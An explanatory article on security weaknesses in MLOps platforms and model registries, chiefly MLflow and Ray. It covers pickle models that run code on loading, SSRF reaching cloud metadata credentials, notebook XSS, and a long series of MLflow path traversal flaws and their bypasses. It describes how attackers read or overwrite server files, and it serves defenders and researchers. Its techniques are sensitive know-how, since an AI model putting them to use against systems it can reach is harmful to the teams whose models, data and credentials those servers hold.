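# Security flaws in MLOps platforms, experiment trackers and model registries

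## What experiment trackers and model registries do, and what they hold

An experiment tracker is a server that records the settings, measurements and output files of each training run of a machine learning model. A model registry is a versioned catalogue of trained models, from which other systems fetch the one to use. Many products combine the two and add tools for running training jobs and putting models into service. These are called MLOps (machine learning operations) platforms. *Security Risks and Best Practices of MLOps* (Calefato, Lanubile and Quaranta, 2024) traces MLOps to DevOps, which automates the path from changed code to a running release. MLOps and DevOps differ mainly in what triggers the work. In an example from *From MLOps to MLOops* (2024), a study of six popular open source platforms by the software security company JFrog, a software team might rebuild its program every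 night because the code has changed, while a machine learning team might retrain its model every night because the data has changed.

Whole teams share these servers. A single server can hold years of a department's models and data, along with the passwords and cloud keys it needs to access their storage.

### The main products

MLflow is an open source platform that the data company Databricks started in 2018 and the Linux Foundation now backs. It tracks experiments, evaluates models, keeps a registry of them and deploys them to production. According to MLflow's *The Open Source AI Engineering Platform for Agents, LLMs & Models*, the platform now also records what applications built on language models do, and includes a gateway that manages a team's credentials for outside model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. ClearML, also open source, has many of the same features and adds queues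 from which worker machines pick up training jobs.

Kubeflow mainly runs jobs. It works on top of Kubernetes, a system that spreads programs over many machines. Its users write a pipeline in Python that prepares the data, trains and evaluates the model, and deploys it if it passes. Weights & Biases (W&B) is a commercial tracker that most customers use as a hosted service, so their records are stored on the company's servers.

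The large cloud companies sell managed versions of these trackers and registries. Databricks, Amazon SageMaker and Microsoft's Azure ML all offer MLflow as a service, and Google's Vertex AI has its own registry. A managed registry usually comes with the provider's access rules. For example, Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog* mentions that an administrator can give data scientists read-only access to production models.

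### From the training script to the server

Suppose a bank's data team uses MLflow while training a model to flag suspicious payments. The training script loads MLflow's client library, the code on a user's machine that talks to the tracker. One setting gives the address of the tracking server, the MLflow process that answers requests to log or read runs, models and files. Each time the script runs, the library opens a new run on the server and sends the training settings (such as how fast the model learns) and the measurements (such as how many frauds it caught) as ordinary web requests.

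The library can attach a username and password, or a token, to these requests, but a plain MLflow server doesn't require either. A new installation is protected because it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. To share the server, a team has to open it to the network. For production use, the MLflow project recommends putting the server behind a reverse proxy (a server that checks logins before passing requests on) or a private network. Without either, anyone who can reach the server can act as a member of the team.

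The server then writes settings, measurements and labels to a database. By default this is a single SQLite file on the server's disk, but busier teams use PostgreSQL or MySQL, and then the server also holds a database password. The server writes artifacts, which are any files that a run produces or uses, to disk or cloud storage called the artifact store. MLflow's *Artifact Stores* lists model weights, images and data files among the typical artifacts. The bank's artifacts could include the fraud model, a plot of its error rate and a table of real customers' payments.

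Artifacts also tend to remain in storage after a user deletes their run. MLflow, for example, keeps a deleted run's metadata and files so that the user can restore it, and they stay until an administrator runs a separate clean-up command. The store can therefore hold a good deal of data that no longer appears in the interface.

### Who holds the keys to the storage

By default, MLflow saves artifacts in a folder on the server's disk. Model weights and datasets are large, so teams soon move them to a storage bucket at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A private bucket accepts only requests with valid credentials, which some person or program must hold.

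In MLflow's default arrangement, proxied access, the tracking server holds the credentials for the storage bucket. The data scientist's script sends the model file to the server, which uploads it to the bucket under its own identity. An administrator sets up the credentials once, and nobody else needs a cloud key. MLflow also presents this arrangement as easier to secure and audit. But because every request reaches the bucket under the server's identity, the bucket cannot distinguish the fraud team's requests from the marketing team's. MLflow warns that users get "an assumed role of access to all artifacts" that the server can reach. The server, or something in front of it, has to enforce any finer rules about who may read what, and if those checks fail, the storage provides no further protection.

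The alternative is direct access, in which the client asks the tracking server only where the files belong, then uploads or downloads them itself with its own credentials. Large files don't pass through the server, and the bucket can apply different rules to different people. However, every laptop and training machine needs a cloud key, which MLflow's documentation says "might not be a good practice" for governing access. The server may need keys as well. For Azure and Google storage, the documentation tells users to configure credentials on both the client and the server. Each experiment also keeps the storage location it had when it was created, so a team that switches from direct to proxied access must create new experiments before its members can give up their keys.

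W&B works in a third way, with presigned URLs. A presigned URL is a web link that grants permission to read or write a particular file for a limited time. According to W&B's *Access BYOB using pre-signed URLs*, the client asks W&B for a link, W&B uses its access to the storage to generate one, and the client then exchanges the file with the storage directly. MLflow has added the same method for some transfers, with download links that last five minutes unless an administrator changes the limit. Anyone who obtains a link before it expires can use it. The server still holds the storage credentials, because it needs them to sign the links.

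In most arrangements, the tracking server has its own cloud identity. An administrator can supply it as a key in the server's settings or in a file on its disk. The tidier option is to assign the machine a role, which is an identity with a list of permissions. Programs on the machine can then get temporary credentials for that role from the instance metadata service, an internal address run by the cloud provider, so nobody has to keep a permanent key on the disk. If the bank's server runs on an Amazon machine whose role allows it to write to the model bucket, the storage library requests credentials from the metadata service and uploads the fraud model with them. The credentials expire after some hours. The weakness is that the service treats a request as legitimate largely because it comes from the machine.

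The server identifies the bank's storage bucket by its name. Amazon bucket names are unique across all customers, so if the bank deletes its bucket and a stranger creates one with the same name, MLflow could keep sending models to the stranger's bucket. An optional setting guards against this by specifying which Amazon account should own the bucket.

### From the registry to production

After a few dozen runs, the team picks the best model and registers it. This creates a registry entry with a model name, a version number, a link to the run that produced the model, and the location of its files (the entry's "source"). The model itself stays in the artifact store. The registration request goes to the same tracking server as before, under the same identity if there is one. MLflow checks the source against an approved pattern, such as one particular bucket, only if an administrator has turned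 this on.

Production systems usually load a model version by its alias, a movable label that points to one version, rather than by its number. In MLflow's example, a service loads whichever version of a model has the alias "champion", and a team changes the model in production by moving the alias to another version. In Google's registry, if a user names no version for production, the platform uses the one with the "default" alias, according to Google Cloud's *How to use model version aliases*. Aliases are meant to let teams change models without changing the production service's code, so anyone with permission to move an alias can decide which version runs in production.

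The service that fetches the model has its own identity, with at least read access to the registry and the files. It may be an application with the model embedded in it, or a dedicated server that answers queries. JFrog's example is Seldon Core, which packages a model as a container (a self-contained bundle of software) and runs it on Kubernetes.

Either way, the service has to load the file, and loading some formats can run code. One of these is pickle, a Python file format. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and by design those instructions can call other functions. The bank's model might well be a pickle, since it is a common way to save models from scikit-learn, a popular Python library. If someone has swapped the file for one with an extra instruction to start another program, that program starts as soon as the service loads the model, before it scores any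 payments, and runs with all the service's permissions. Pickle is not the only format with this risk. JFrog's researchers rigged a model in another format, Keras H5, to open the calculator on the machine that loaded it.

Each handoff of the payments model relied on trust. The tracking server accepted what the client sent, the bucket accepted the server's credentials, and the production service accepted whatever the registry pointed to.

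### Terms for the flaws

Path traversal, a recurring flaw in this kind of software, lets a request reach files outside the folder it should be confined to. Tracking servers are exposed to it because they accept file names from users. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so an artifact name with enough of them can lead out of the run's folder to, say, the file with the database password. The server should work out where the path leads and refuse the request if that is outside the folder, but this check is easy to get wrong. Of the 56 MLflow security advisories that the package index ecosyste.ms listed in January 2026, 18 have path or directory traversal in the title.

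Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests to addresses the outsider chooses. Trackers have legitimate reasons to send requests, such as when MLflow's registry notifies another system through a webhook, a message sent to a web address that the user supplies. If the server does not check the address properly, an outsider can supply an internal one that only the server can reach. The most dangerous target on a cloud machine is the instance metadata service, which returns credentials because the request comes from the machine itself. If the server passes the reply back, the outsider gets those credentials.

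Researchers and vendors track such flaws by CVE number, which includes a year and identifies an entry in the public list of known vulnerabilities. Many entries also have a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10 based on factors such as whether an attacker needs a login and how much damage can follow. For example, CVE-2026-64849 is an SSRF flaw in MLflow's webhooks that attackers can exploit without a login. It has a score of 9.3, in the "critical" range, and attackers used it to steal cloud credentials in August 2026, as reported in SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*. CVSS scores don't measure how many servers have a flaw.

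### How widely people use MLflow

News reports used download counts to convey that flaw's reach, but the counts differed. Ahmed (2026), in *Attackers Exploit Critical Flaw in MLflow*, gave 30 million downloads a month, and SecurityWeek gave more than 60 million. Both numbers come from the MLflow project. Its home page, *Open Source AI Engineering Platform*, advertised over 30 million in April 2026, while its current description on PyPI, the public repository from which Python users install packages, lists over 60 million.

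Most of the gap probably depends on which packages are counted. MLflow has three main Python packages. In January 2026, ecosyste.ms reported 25.6 million monthly downloads for the full mlflow, 26.0 million for the lightweight mlflow-skinny and 9.1 million for the small mlflow-tracing, or nearly 61 million together. That total counts many installations more than once, because the full package requires the other two, as PyPI Stats' *mlflow* shows, and one fresh install can add three downloads. The 30 million figure is closer to the downloads of the full package alone, though the project does not say what it counts.

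Downloads had barely changed by mid-2026. In May, the full package had 26.1 million downloads a month, according to PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to mlflow-skinny*, which cautions that counts may include automated software builds and copies made by mirror sites.

The 26 million figure is more useful for assessing the security of tracking servers, since mlflow-skinny doesn't include the server. But it is still far above the number of servers, because data scientists who need only the client library often install the full package, and an automated test system may download it many times a day.

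## Flaws built into the design and flaws in the code

In its August 2024 write-up of the six-platform study, which had produced more than 20 CVEs, JFrog divided vulnerabilities in MLOps platforms into two kinds. An "implementation vulnerability" is a mistake in the code, which should get a CVE number and a patch. An "inherent vulnerability" comes from a format or feature working as designed, so there is nothing to patch, and users are protected only if they already know about the danger.

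JFrog explained the idea with an imaginary Python package containing a function that extracts pickle data from a message and loads it, so a stranger's message could run code. JFrog thought most people would not call this a vulnerability in the package, because Python's documentation already warns against loading untrusted pickles, the function has "unpickle" in its name, and such a function usually can't be fixed without making it less useful. Python developers know this from long experience, but JFrog was concerned that users of machine learning, a newer field, may not know which routine actions carry the same risk.

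### Models and datasets that run code

Loading a model is the best-known of these actions. JFrog found that most model formats in use in 2024 could run code on loading. It had already seen malicious models aimed at data scientists on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and datasets. Knowing about the danger only partly protects data scientists, because loading models is part of their job. JFrog recommended using formats that don't support running code, such as Safetensors, and scanning models in any other format before use.

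Such formats limit the damage a stranger's file can do, but they don't make it harmless. XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, can load a model from JSON, a plain text format. XGBoost's *Security disclosure* calls it impractical to check a supplied model file for every possible problem. It warns that a manipulated file might crash the user's program, which is a much smaller problem than a stranger's code running with the user's permissions. It suggests testing models in an isolated environment first.

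Datasets are less often dangerous. JFrog found only one library that ran code when loading them, Hugging Face's Datasets. A dataset on Hugging Face's site could include a Python script with the same name as the dataset, which the library would download and run by default. A user could load a dataset with two lines of code without ever learning that it involved a script. About two months before JFrog published its study, Hugging Face released version 2.20.0, which runs these scripts only if the user sets an explicit flag. The inherent danger remained, but users now had to accept it knowingly.

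### How a notebook turns a display bug into code execution

The third inherent danger JFrog describes is in Jupyter, a web application in which data scientists write and run code in blocks called cells and see each cell's output below it. The output can include HTML and JavaScript. The browser runs that JavaScript as part of the notebook page, without isolating it, so a script in the output can add a new cell, fill it with Python code and run it.

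Cross-site scripting (XSS) is a flaw that lets an outsider insert JavaScript into a page that someone else views. The script can then do roughly what the victim could do on that site. In Jupyter, the victim can run any Python code on the machine that hosts the notebook, so the script can too.

One example is CVE-2024-27132, which affected MLflow Recipes, a feature that ran a training procedure from a configuration file. JFrog's *MLflow untrusted recipe XSS* (2024) explains that MLflow inserted values from the recipe into an HTML template without removing or disabling any scripts in them. When a user ran a recipe in Jupyter, any script hidden in it passed into the notebook's output. The browser then ran the script, which could create and run a Python cell. An attacker could publish a malicious recipe or alter a trustworthy one as it crossed an insecure network. Users would have had little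 reason to fear a recipe from a stranger, because recipes were written in YAML, a text format that JFrog considers inherently safe.

JFrog's *MLflow untrusted dataset XSS* (2024) describes a related flaw, CVE-2024-27133, in which the script comes from a dataset's fields, so even a recipe the user wrote could trigger the attack.

Scorers disagreed about how serious the recipe flaw was. The CVE Program's *Insufficient sanitization in MLflow leads to XSS when running an untrusted recipe* (2024) lists JFrog's score of 7.5, while *CVE-2024-27132* (2024), in the open source vulnerability database OSV, lists 9.6. JFrog rated the attack as difficult and its effects as confined to the vulnerable component, whereas the 9.6 score is based on an easy attack whose effects spread further.

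Both flaws affected MLflow up to version 2.9.2. MLflow's developers corrected the recipe code and, according to the migration guide, removed Recipes in version 3. Neither change affects how Jupyter handles output, so another XSS flaw in a machine learning library could have the same result. JFrog advises treating every such flaw as potential code execution. It also released XSSGuard, an extension for JupyterLab (the current version of the notebook interface) that isolates risky output from the rest of the page.

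### When a coding mistake makes an inherent danger worse

Since a model can run code, a platform that accepts models from many users has to limit what that code can reach. JFrog tested this on Seldon Core and a similar system, KServe, and was able to run code on both by uploading a malicious model. KServe isolated each model well, so an attacker would have needed a second flaw, such as one in the Linux kernel, to reach other models or datasets. Seldon Core put all its models in the same container, so a malicious model could copy the others or change their answers.

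Pickle can also make a small mistake much more serious. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4137* describes how MLflow versions before 3.11.0 created temporary folders with permissions that were too loose. Other users of the same machine or shared drive could change the files inside, including downloaded models. If a model was pickled, they could run code with the permissions of whoever loaded it, whereas changing a model in a data-only format might have spoiled someone's predictions.

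### The CVEs for loading pickles

MLflow got nine CVEs in June 2024 for loading pickles, which by JFrog's reasoning should not itself get a CVE. The *MLflow Vulnerability Report* (2024) from HiddenLayer, a company that sells security products for AI, covers all nine (CVE-2024-37052 to CVE-2024-37060), each with a score of 8.8. Two concern scikit-learn models. The others concern the loaders for PyTorch, TensorFlow, LightGBM, LangChain and pmdarima (a forecasting library), MLflow's general-purpose Python loader, and a part of Recipes. In most of these cases, an attacker uploads a malicious model to the tracking server, and its code runs on the machine of whoever loads it. The PyTorch loader had worked this way since MLflow 0.5.0.

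The argument against these CVEs is that MLflow was working as its users intended. They had saved models as pickles, and blocking pickles would have stopped those models from loading. The same report includes a tenth CVE, CVE-2024-37061, for MLflow Projects, which are packages that contain a command to run. HiddenLayer objected that running a stranger's project also runs the stranger's command, but that is hard to separate from the purpose of the feature.

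MLflow's users, however, have less warning than the users of JFrog's hypothetical package. They call a function named "load_model", which doesn't suggest a pickle. The file often comes from their own company's registry, which looks trustworthy, but if the server has no logins, anyone on the network could have put it there. A fix was also possible, since MLflow later added safer formats and a way to refuse pickles. The objection that pickle is a known danger therefore applies more strongly to MLflow's developers than to its users.

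It is unclear what MLflow's maintainers thought of the reports at the time. HiddenLayer's timeline lists a first report on December 20, 2023, repeated follow-ups by email and LinkedIn, and an acknowledgement on February 27, 2024. It includes no patch and no sign that the maintainers disputed the reports. HiddenLayer published its findings on June 4.

Vulnerability databases don't handle this kind of problem well. *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting mlflow package* (2024), from the security company Snyk, states that the LangChain flaw has no fixed version. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1644* gives 2.14.1 as the last version affected by the LightGBM flaw. But MLflow still allows pickles by default, so a scanner that relied on OSV's range could mark a newer version as safe even though it carries the same risk.

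Researchers still get CVEs for unsafe loading. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* page lists CVE-2026-3071, from February 2026, for the way the Flair library loads language models.

### MLflow's present policy on pickles

MLflow still loads pickled models unless an administrator tells it not to. According to MLflow's *Pickle-Free Model format*, this is for backward compatibility. The documentation recommends safer formats where possible and announces that they will become the default in an upcoming release. (For scikit-learn the page is inconsistent, and describes the safer format in one place as already the default.)

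The replacement for scikit-learn models is the skops format, which loads only object types that it recognises or that the user has listed as trusted. PyTorch models can be saved as a graph of their calculations, but this requires an example input when saving and doesn't work for every model. For LangChain and custom Python models, MLflow can save the Python source code and run it again on loading. This avoids pickle but still runs code that came with the model, so the main benefit is that a person can read the source first.

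Administrators who want to refuse such code have had two switches. The older one blocks only pickles and files made with cloudpickle, a related tool. Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* dates the newer one to version 3.18.0, released on November 4, 2026. The newer switch also blocks other models, including those that come with their own source code. It blocks every model that goes through MLflow's general-purpose loader, because those models name the Python module that loads them. The built-in command for serving models uses that loader, so a team that depends on the command would have to change how it serves models before using the switch.

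Once MLflow offered a way to block pickles, any gap in the block became an ordinary coding mistake. SecureLayer7's *mlflow statsmodels flavor MLFLOW_ALLOW_PICKLE_DESERIALIZATION bypass RCE* describes one such gap. The loader for statsmodels, a statistics library, did not check the older switch, so it loaded pickles even when an administrator had forbidden them. MLflow added the missing check in version 3.15.0. Version 3.18.0 fixed a related problem in the PyTorch loader, which imported a module named in the model's files before it checked whether pickles were allowed. The underlying behaviour is the same as in HiddenLayer's report, but here the code failed to enforce MLflow's own restriction, which a patch could fix.

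Databricks is an exception, because most of these models load on its platform regardless of how the switches are set. MLflow's explanation is that Databricks' managed artifact store protects models from unauthorised changes. That is a reasonable defence against an outsider who swaps a file in the store, but it doesn't stop someone with permission to upload from adding a malicious model. It also doesn't protect copies that have left the store, which the loose folder permissions in CVE-2026-4137 exposed. Shared drives made that flaw especially serious, and Rapid7 singles out Databricks for having them on by default.

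### Ray and the controlled network

The longest-running dispute concerns Ray, Anyscale's open source system for running AI workloads across many machines. Ray accepts jobs over the network and runs them, and the affected versions did not require a login. In August 2023, researchers at the security firm Bishop Fox found that anyone who could reach a Ray server could therefore run code on it. This became CVE-2023-48022, which Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* gives a score of 9.8.

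Ray's maintainers rejected the report. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), from the US government's vulnerability database, labels the entry "Disputed" and gives their reason, which is that Ray's documentation says not to use it outside "a strictly controlled network environment". On this view, Ray is designed to run submitted code, and someone who exposes it to the internet has misused it.

JFrog called the requirement unreasonable because very few of the people who deploy Ray can enforce it. Attacks on Ray support that objection. According to Wiz, attackers have exploited the open job service since September 2023, and JFrog cites research by the security company Oligo that found thousands of affected servers. A warning in the documentation evidently did not keep those servers off the internet. This shows that the default was dangerous, but not whether the code contained an error.

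The case also shows a weakness in JFrog's scheme, because a maintainer can nearly always describe a missing login as a design decision. JFrog counts missing logins as implementation vulnerabilities, which are supposed to get CVEs, but acknowledges that most of those it found in pipeline platforms never got one.

The CVE system has not settled the question either. Ray 2.52.0 added login tokens in November 2025 but left them off by default, and the security firm VulnCheck assigned a new number, CVE-2025-34351, to that default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled By Default Insecure Configuration* scored it 9.3. The number was withdrawn less than two weeks later. According to a notice in the public database GCVE (2025), MITRE, the non-profit organisation that oversees much of the CVE system, requested the withdrawal because the assignment had not identified "a valid vulnerability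 based on the vendor's product security model" and conflicted with the 2023 entry. Yet the 2023 entry, which covers much the same problem, is still on the list. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also carries the withdrawal notice but still displays a "critical" rating.

Anyscale did accept a different Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593. Saglam (2026), writing for the company in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that Ray rejected requests labelled as coming from a browser, to stop web pages from sending jobs to a copy running on a developer's laptop. But scripts in Firefox and Safari can change that label. Attackers could combine this with a trick that makes the browser treat an outside site as the developer's own machine. If the developer visited a malicious page, attackers could then run commands on the laptop.

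Nobody disputed this CVE, because Ray had a check and it failed. Anyscale fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0. In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to the KEV catalogue, its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Saglam recommends login tokens as an extra defence, because a malicious page that reaches Ray still can't guess the token. Tokens are still optional, but Anyscale says it is working towards turning them on by default.

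## How MLflow's file-path checks failed

MLflow's many path traversal flaws are what JFrog calls implementation vulnerabilities. The developers wrote checks to stop the server from returning files outside the intended directories, but the checks had gaps. They usually closed each gap quickly, but researchers usually found another, because most of the fixes examined the text of an address rather than which file MLflow would open.

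### The first flaw, CVE-2023-1177

The security company Protect AI found CVE-2023-1177 and made it public in March 2023. According to the company's *Hacking AI* (2023), its researchers came across the flaw after they installed MLflow on their own machine and recorded the requests that the web interface sent to the server as they clicked around.

When they pressed the "Register Model" button, they only had to choose a model. The resulting request also contained the model version's source (the location of its files), which the interface did not show. They replaced the source with the path to a private SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to a machine remotely. The server accepted the change, but nothing new appeared in the interface. Then they noticed in their recording that a request for an artifact had returned an internal error.

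MLflow had two functions for fetching artifacts. The documented one fetched a file from a run and refused file names that led out of the run's folder. The researchers had already tried and failed to get past this check. The other, undocumented function fetched a file belonging to a model version. It treated the version's source as a folder and looked there for whatever file name the user gave. The error had occurred because the researchers had entered a file as the source instead of a folder. They changed the source to the folder that held the key and requested the key by name, and the server sent it.

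In the bank example, an outsider could have registered a new version of the fraud model with the folder holding the server's passwords as its source, then downloaded the password file as if it were part of the model. A check for two dots in the file name would not have stopped this, because the outsider would have changed which folder MLflow permitted and could then request the file by a name with no dots.

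The outsider needed no login and no knowledge of how the server was set up. Protect AI found that the flaw exposed every file the account running the server could read. Its researchers named SSH keys, Amazon credentials and configuration files containing database passwords as the most valuable targets. The flaw also exposed files in any remote storage the server could access, according to *CVE-2023-1177* (2023), an entry in GitLab's public advisory database. GitLab notes that a companion flaw, CVE-2023-1176, revealed only whether a particular file existed.

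MLflow's developers fixed CVE-2023-1177 in version 2.2.1. Customers of Databricks' managed MLflow and of MLflow on Azure ML were never at risk from it, because those services do not use the commands that start the open source server.

### A single dot

The developers wrote their first fix in February 2023, a month before the flaw became public. It included a shared function that checked the text of a file path to judge whether it was safe. The function rejected any path that contained a separator other than the forward slash, used two dots as a folder name, or started from the root of the disk. The developers also stopped users from giving an ordinary local folder as a model's source.

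Four days after Protect AI's announcement, a researcher with the username iamnoooob reported a way around the repair. The report came through huntr, which pays people for finding such flaws. Protect AI's follow-up to *Hacking AI* (2023) explains that MLflow identified forbidden folders by how their paths began. In a file path, a single dot means "this folder", so adding one changes the text without changing where it leads. The repair did not account for this, so MLflow accepted the altered path without identifying it as a local folder, again giving outsiders access to the whole disk.

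Sources disagree about which release fixed the single-dot flaw. Protect AI gave 2.2.3, but the release list in OSV's *GHSA-83fm-w79m-64r5* (2023) goes straight from 2.2.2 to 2.3.0. The flaw is probably the one in GitLab's *CVE-2023-2780* (2023), which gives little detail except that the flaw bypassed the fix for CVE-2023-1177 and was itself fixed in 2.3.0. The discrepancy makes little practical difference, because version 2.3.0 had another flaw.

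### Remote addresses

A model's source can also be the address of a storage server or cloud bucket, and MLflow's restrictions on local folders did not apply to those addresses. In April 2023, GitHub user pakesson-truesec privately reported that an outsider could escape the model's folder on the storage server by adding "../" sequences to the end of a remote address. This path traversal flaw became CVE-2023-2356. NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2023-2356* classifies the cause as missing code, because MLflow did not check remote addresses for these sequences. According to Protect AI, the flaw exposed only the remote storage, not the tracking server's own disk.

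Wilson (2023), in *Disable ability to provide relative paths in sources*, added the missing check on April 20, and MLflow released it a week later in version 2.3.1. The new code took the path from the address and worked out where it would lead after following all the dots. If the result differed from the path the user had written, MLflow refused the address. Wilson also added tests to confirm that MLflow rejected two-dot steps in several kinds of address, including those for Amazon buckets and FTP servers.

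This was an improvement because the code now worked out a destination instead of only searching for suspicious characters. But it used the destination only to test whether the path was written in its simplest form, not whether the path was inside a permitted folder. It also checked only one part of the address, and over the next year and a half researchers found several flaws in how MLflow handled the rest.

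### When the checked text and the opened file differ

A web address can have other parts after the path. A semicolon introduces parameters, a question mark introduces a query (such as search terms), and a "#" introduces a fragment, which browsers use to jump to a heading on a page. On a disk, "#" is an ordinary character that can appear in a file or folder name.

Suppose a team has two folders on its server, "/team/plots" and "/team/plots#old", and wants visitors to see only the first. A visitor requests "file:///team/plots#old". The checking code parses this as a URL, so it ignores "#old" as a fragment and checks only "/team/plots", which is permitted. Another part of the program then removes "file://" from the original text and uses everything that remains as the path, which opens "/team/plots#old".

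The two pieces of code in this example follow different rules, each reasonable on its own, so the program checks one location and opens another. In the real attacks, the part of the input that MLflow ignored during the check contained steps leading out of the permitted folder.

The first MLflow flaw of this kind seems to have been CVE-2023-6909, from December 2023. GitLab's *CVE-2023-6909* (2023) gives little more than the category and the fixed version, 2.9.2, but later entries imply that the attacker hid the extra steps after a question mark. The fix evidently covered only question marks, because in CVE-2024-1483 an attacker could do the same thing in version 2.9.2 with "#" in place of "?", according to the vulnerability database OpenCVE (2024). A third flaw, CVE-2024-1593, involved the semicolon. Snyk's *Path Traversal Affecting mlflow package, versions [,2.11.3)* (2024) credits its discovery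 to a researcher called haxatron and gives 2.11.3 as the fixed version.

CVE-2024-1594 also involved "#", but in a different field. A user who creates an experiment can choose where its artifacts are stored. GCVE's *Local File Read via Path Traversal in mlflow/mlflow* (2024) describes how an attacker could put a fragment in that location to read files from the server. Protect AI's researchers had noticed this field in 2023, before they found CVE-2023-1177. They suspected that it would need perfect filtering, but moved on because the server did nothing with the location when a user created an experiment through the web interface. MLflow did use the location later, when somebody requested a file.

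The "#" problem returned in version 2.11.0. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package* describes the flaw as another bypass of the patch for CVE-2023-6909. The developers seem to have fixed one separator or field at a time.

CVE-2024-8859 came from the same mistake in MLflow's code for the Databricks File System (DBFS). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1638* (2026) says that MLflow checked only the path part of a DBFS address, then attached the whole address to a local file path. An attacker could hide steps in the unchecked parts, as in the earlier flaws. Fewer teams were at risk, because the attack worked only if a team used DBFS and had made it available as a folder on the server. MLflow's developers fixed the flaw in a test release of version 2.17.0, over a year after Wilson's repair.

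CVE-2023-1177, the original flaw, has a CVSS score of 9.8, while CVE-2024-1483, CVE-2024-1594 and CVE-2024-8859 each have 7.5, even though all four let an outsider read files from the server without a login. The 7.5 scores reflect only the loss of confidentiality. The 9.8 score also counts the ability to change data and shut the system down, which makes sense only if it includes what an attacker could do next with a stolen key. A team that prioritizes fixes by score might therefore put off a flaw that is about as dangerous as the original.

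### Other ways to check the wrong thing

Web addresses also use codes for some characters, such as "%20" for a space, which a program has to decode before looking for the file. This is another way a program can check one path and then use a different one. In CVE-2024-1558, MLflow checked a decoded copy of the model's source but saved the original. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1653* (2026) lists 2.12.1 as the version that fixed it.

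MLflow's function for deleting artifacts had the reverse problem, because it decoded the path once too often. The percent sign is itself encoded as "%25", so "%2520" becomes "%20" after one round of decoding and a space after two. A check that runs between the two rounds misses any character that appears only after the second. GitLab's list of advisories describes how an attacker could use this to delete whole folders anywhere on the server's disk.

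In another case, MLflow's shared function returned a cleaned-up version of each path, but the code that called it kept using the original, according to an analysis of CVE-2023-6976 by the security company Miggo. Version 2.9.2 fixed this by using the returned version. OSV's *GHSA-wv8q-4f85-2p8p* (2023) reports that, until then, an outsider could write files of any kind anywhere the server process had permission to write.

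MLflow could also apply the wrong check. It had separate rules for local and remote addresses. GitLab's *CVE-2024-3573* (2024) describes how the function that distinguished between them mistook some local addresses for remote ones, so MLflow did not apply the stricter local rules to them. The developers fixed this in version 2.10.0.

Windows servers had a simpler problem. The shared function looked for a leading slash, which marks a full path on Linux and macOS. A full Windows path normally starts with a drive letter, such as "C:", and can use forward slashes, so it could pass all three tests. This was reported to huntr on April 28, 2023, one day after version 2.3.1 was released. Vulners' *Multiple path traversals on Windows hosts* (2023) reproduces the report, which identifies seven places where MLflow relied on the function: two for listing files, three for downloading, one for writing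 and one for deleting. The reporter described the result as essentially full control of the server's files, though the deletion and one of the downloads failed in the reporter's own tests. The flaw became CVE-2023-3765, and NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2023-3765* gives 2.5.0 as the first safe version.

### The prompt tag that skipped the check

In CVE-2026-2614, a new feature reopened an old vulnerability in MLflow. The registry now stores prompts (text instructions for a language model) as well as models, and uses a tag to distinguish them. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2614* (2026) explains that MLflow did not check the source of a new model version if the request included the prompt tag. The developers presumably thought a prompt had no model files to point to, but any outsider could add the tag to a request and give a local folder as the source.

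The check on the source was the only protection. When someone later asked for a file, MLflow used the saved source without checking it again or checking whether the entry was supposed to be a prompt. The attack therefore needed none of the tricks with dots, separators or codes, and was much like the one Protect AI had found three years earlier, in which an outsider chose a folder and then requested a file from it.

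The flaw affected version 3.9.0 and earlier. Vulners lists February 10, 2026 as the date the flaw was reported to huntr, and MLflow released the fix in version 3.10.0 ten days later, according to CrowdSec's *MLflow Authentication Bypass (CVE-2026-2652)* (2026). The CVE entry appeared on May 11, 80 days after the fix. During that time, anyone could have worked out what had changed by comparing the two versions of the open source code, but administrators who relied on CVE alerts had no notice of the flaw.

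### How writing a file leads to running code

A flaw that only lets outsiders read files does not directly let them run code. To take over the server, an intruder has to find a credential in those files, such as an SSH key, and log in with it. If the server holds no such credentials, or if a firewall blocks remote logins, the intruder may only be able to read files.

Writing files is usually more dangerous than reading them, because computers run some files automatically. On many Linux machines, a file called .bashrc in a user's home folder contains commands that run whenever the user opens a terminal. Python also has start-up files that can run code each time a Python program begins. An intruder who can overwrite one of these files can add a command and wait for someone to log in or for Python to restart, without having to find a key. They could also add their own key to the list of SSH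 keys that the server accepts.

CVE-2023-6018 allowed this kind of overwriting. When MLflow downloads a model from remote storage, it requests a list of files and saves each one under its listed name. *MLflow CVE-2023-6018*, by the network security vendor SonicWall, explains that MLflow joined these names to the path of its download folder without checking them. A malicious storage server could list a name that led out of the folder, or a full path to somewhere else, and MLflow would save the file there. Outsiders could choose which server MLflow contacted because they could set a model's source without logging in. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-417* (2026) gives .bashrc as an example of a file an attacker might overwrite, and lists 2.9.2 as the fixed version.

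CVE-2024-0520 worked in a similar way, but the victim had to load a dataset from a malicious website. NVD's *CVE-2024-0520 Detail* explains that MLflow took the downloaded file's name from the web server's reply or from the dataset's web address, and used that name to decide where to save the file. The website's operator could therefore choose which files to overwrite on the machine that loaded the dataset, which could easily be a data scientist's laptop. The NVD entry lists the affected version as "8.2.1", but MLflow has never had a release with that number. GitLab's *CVE-2024-0520* (2024) lists every version before 2.9.0 as affected.

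In both flaws, the dangerous name could arrive in a reply from another server. Developers who are careful about what users type can easily overlook this, because the program itself requested the reply. Protect AI (2024) included CVE-2024-0520 in a January 2024 report, along with a second flaw that let attackers overwrite files and a third that let them read files. None of the three affected Databricks' managed service.

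Archives can cause the same problem. A tar archive stores a name for each file it contains, and a program that unpacks it normally creates files under those names. GitLab's list includes two entries from 2026 about MLflow code that unpacked archives without checking the names inside, so a malicious archive could overwrite files elsewhere on the machine. Both entries include a particular warning about systems shared by several teams, where one team's archive could damage another's files.

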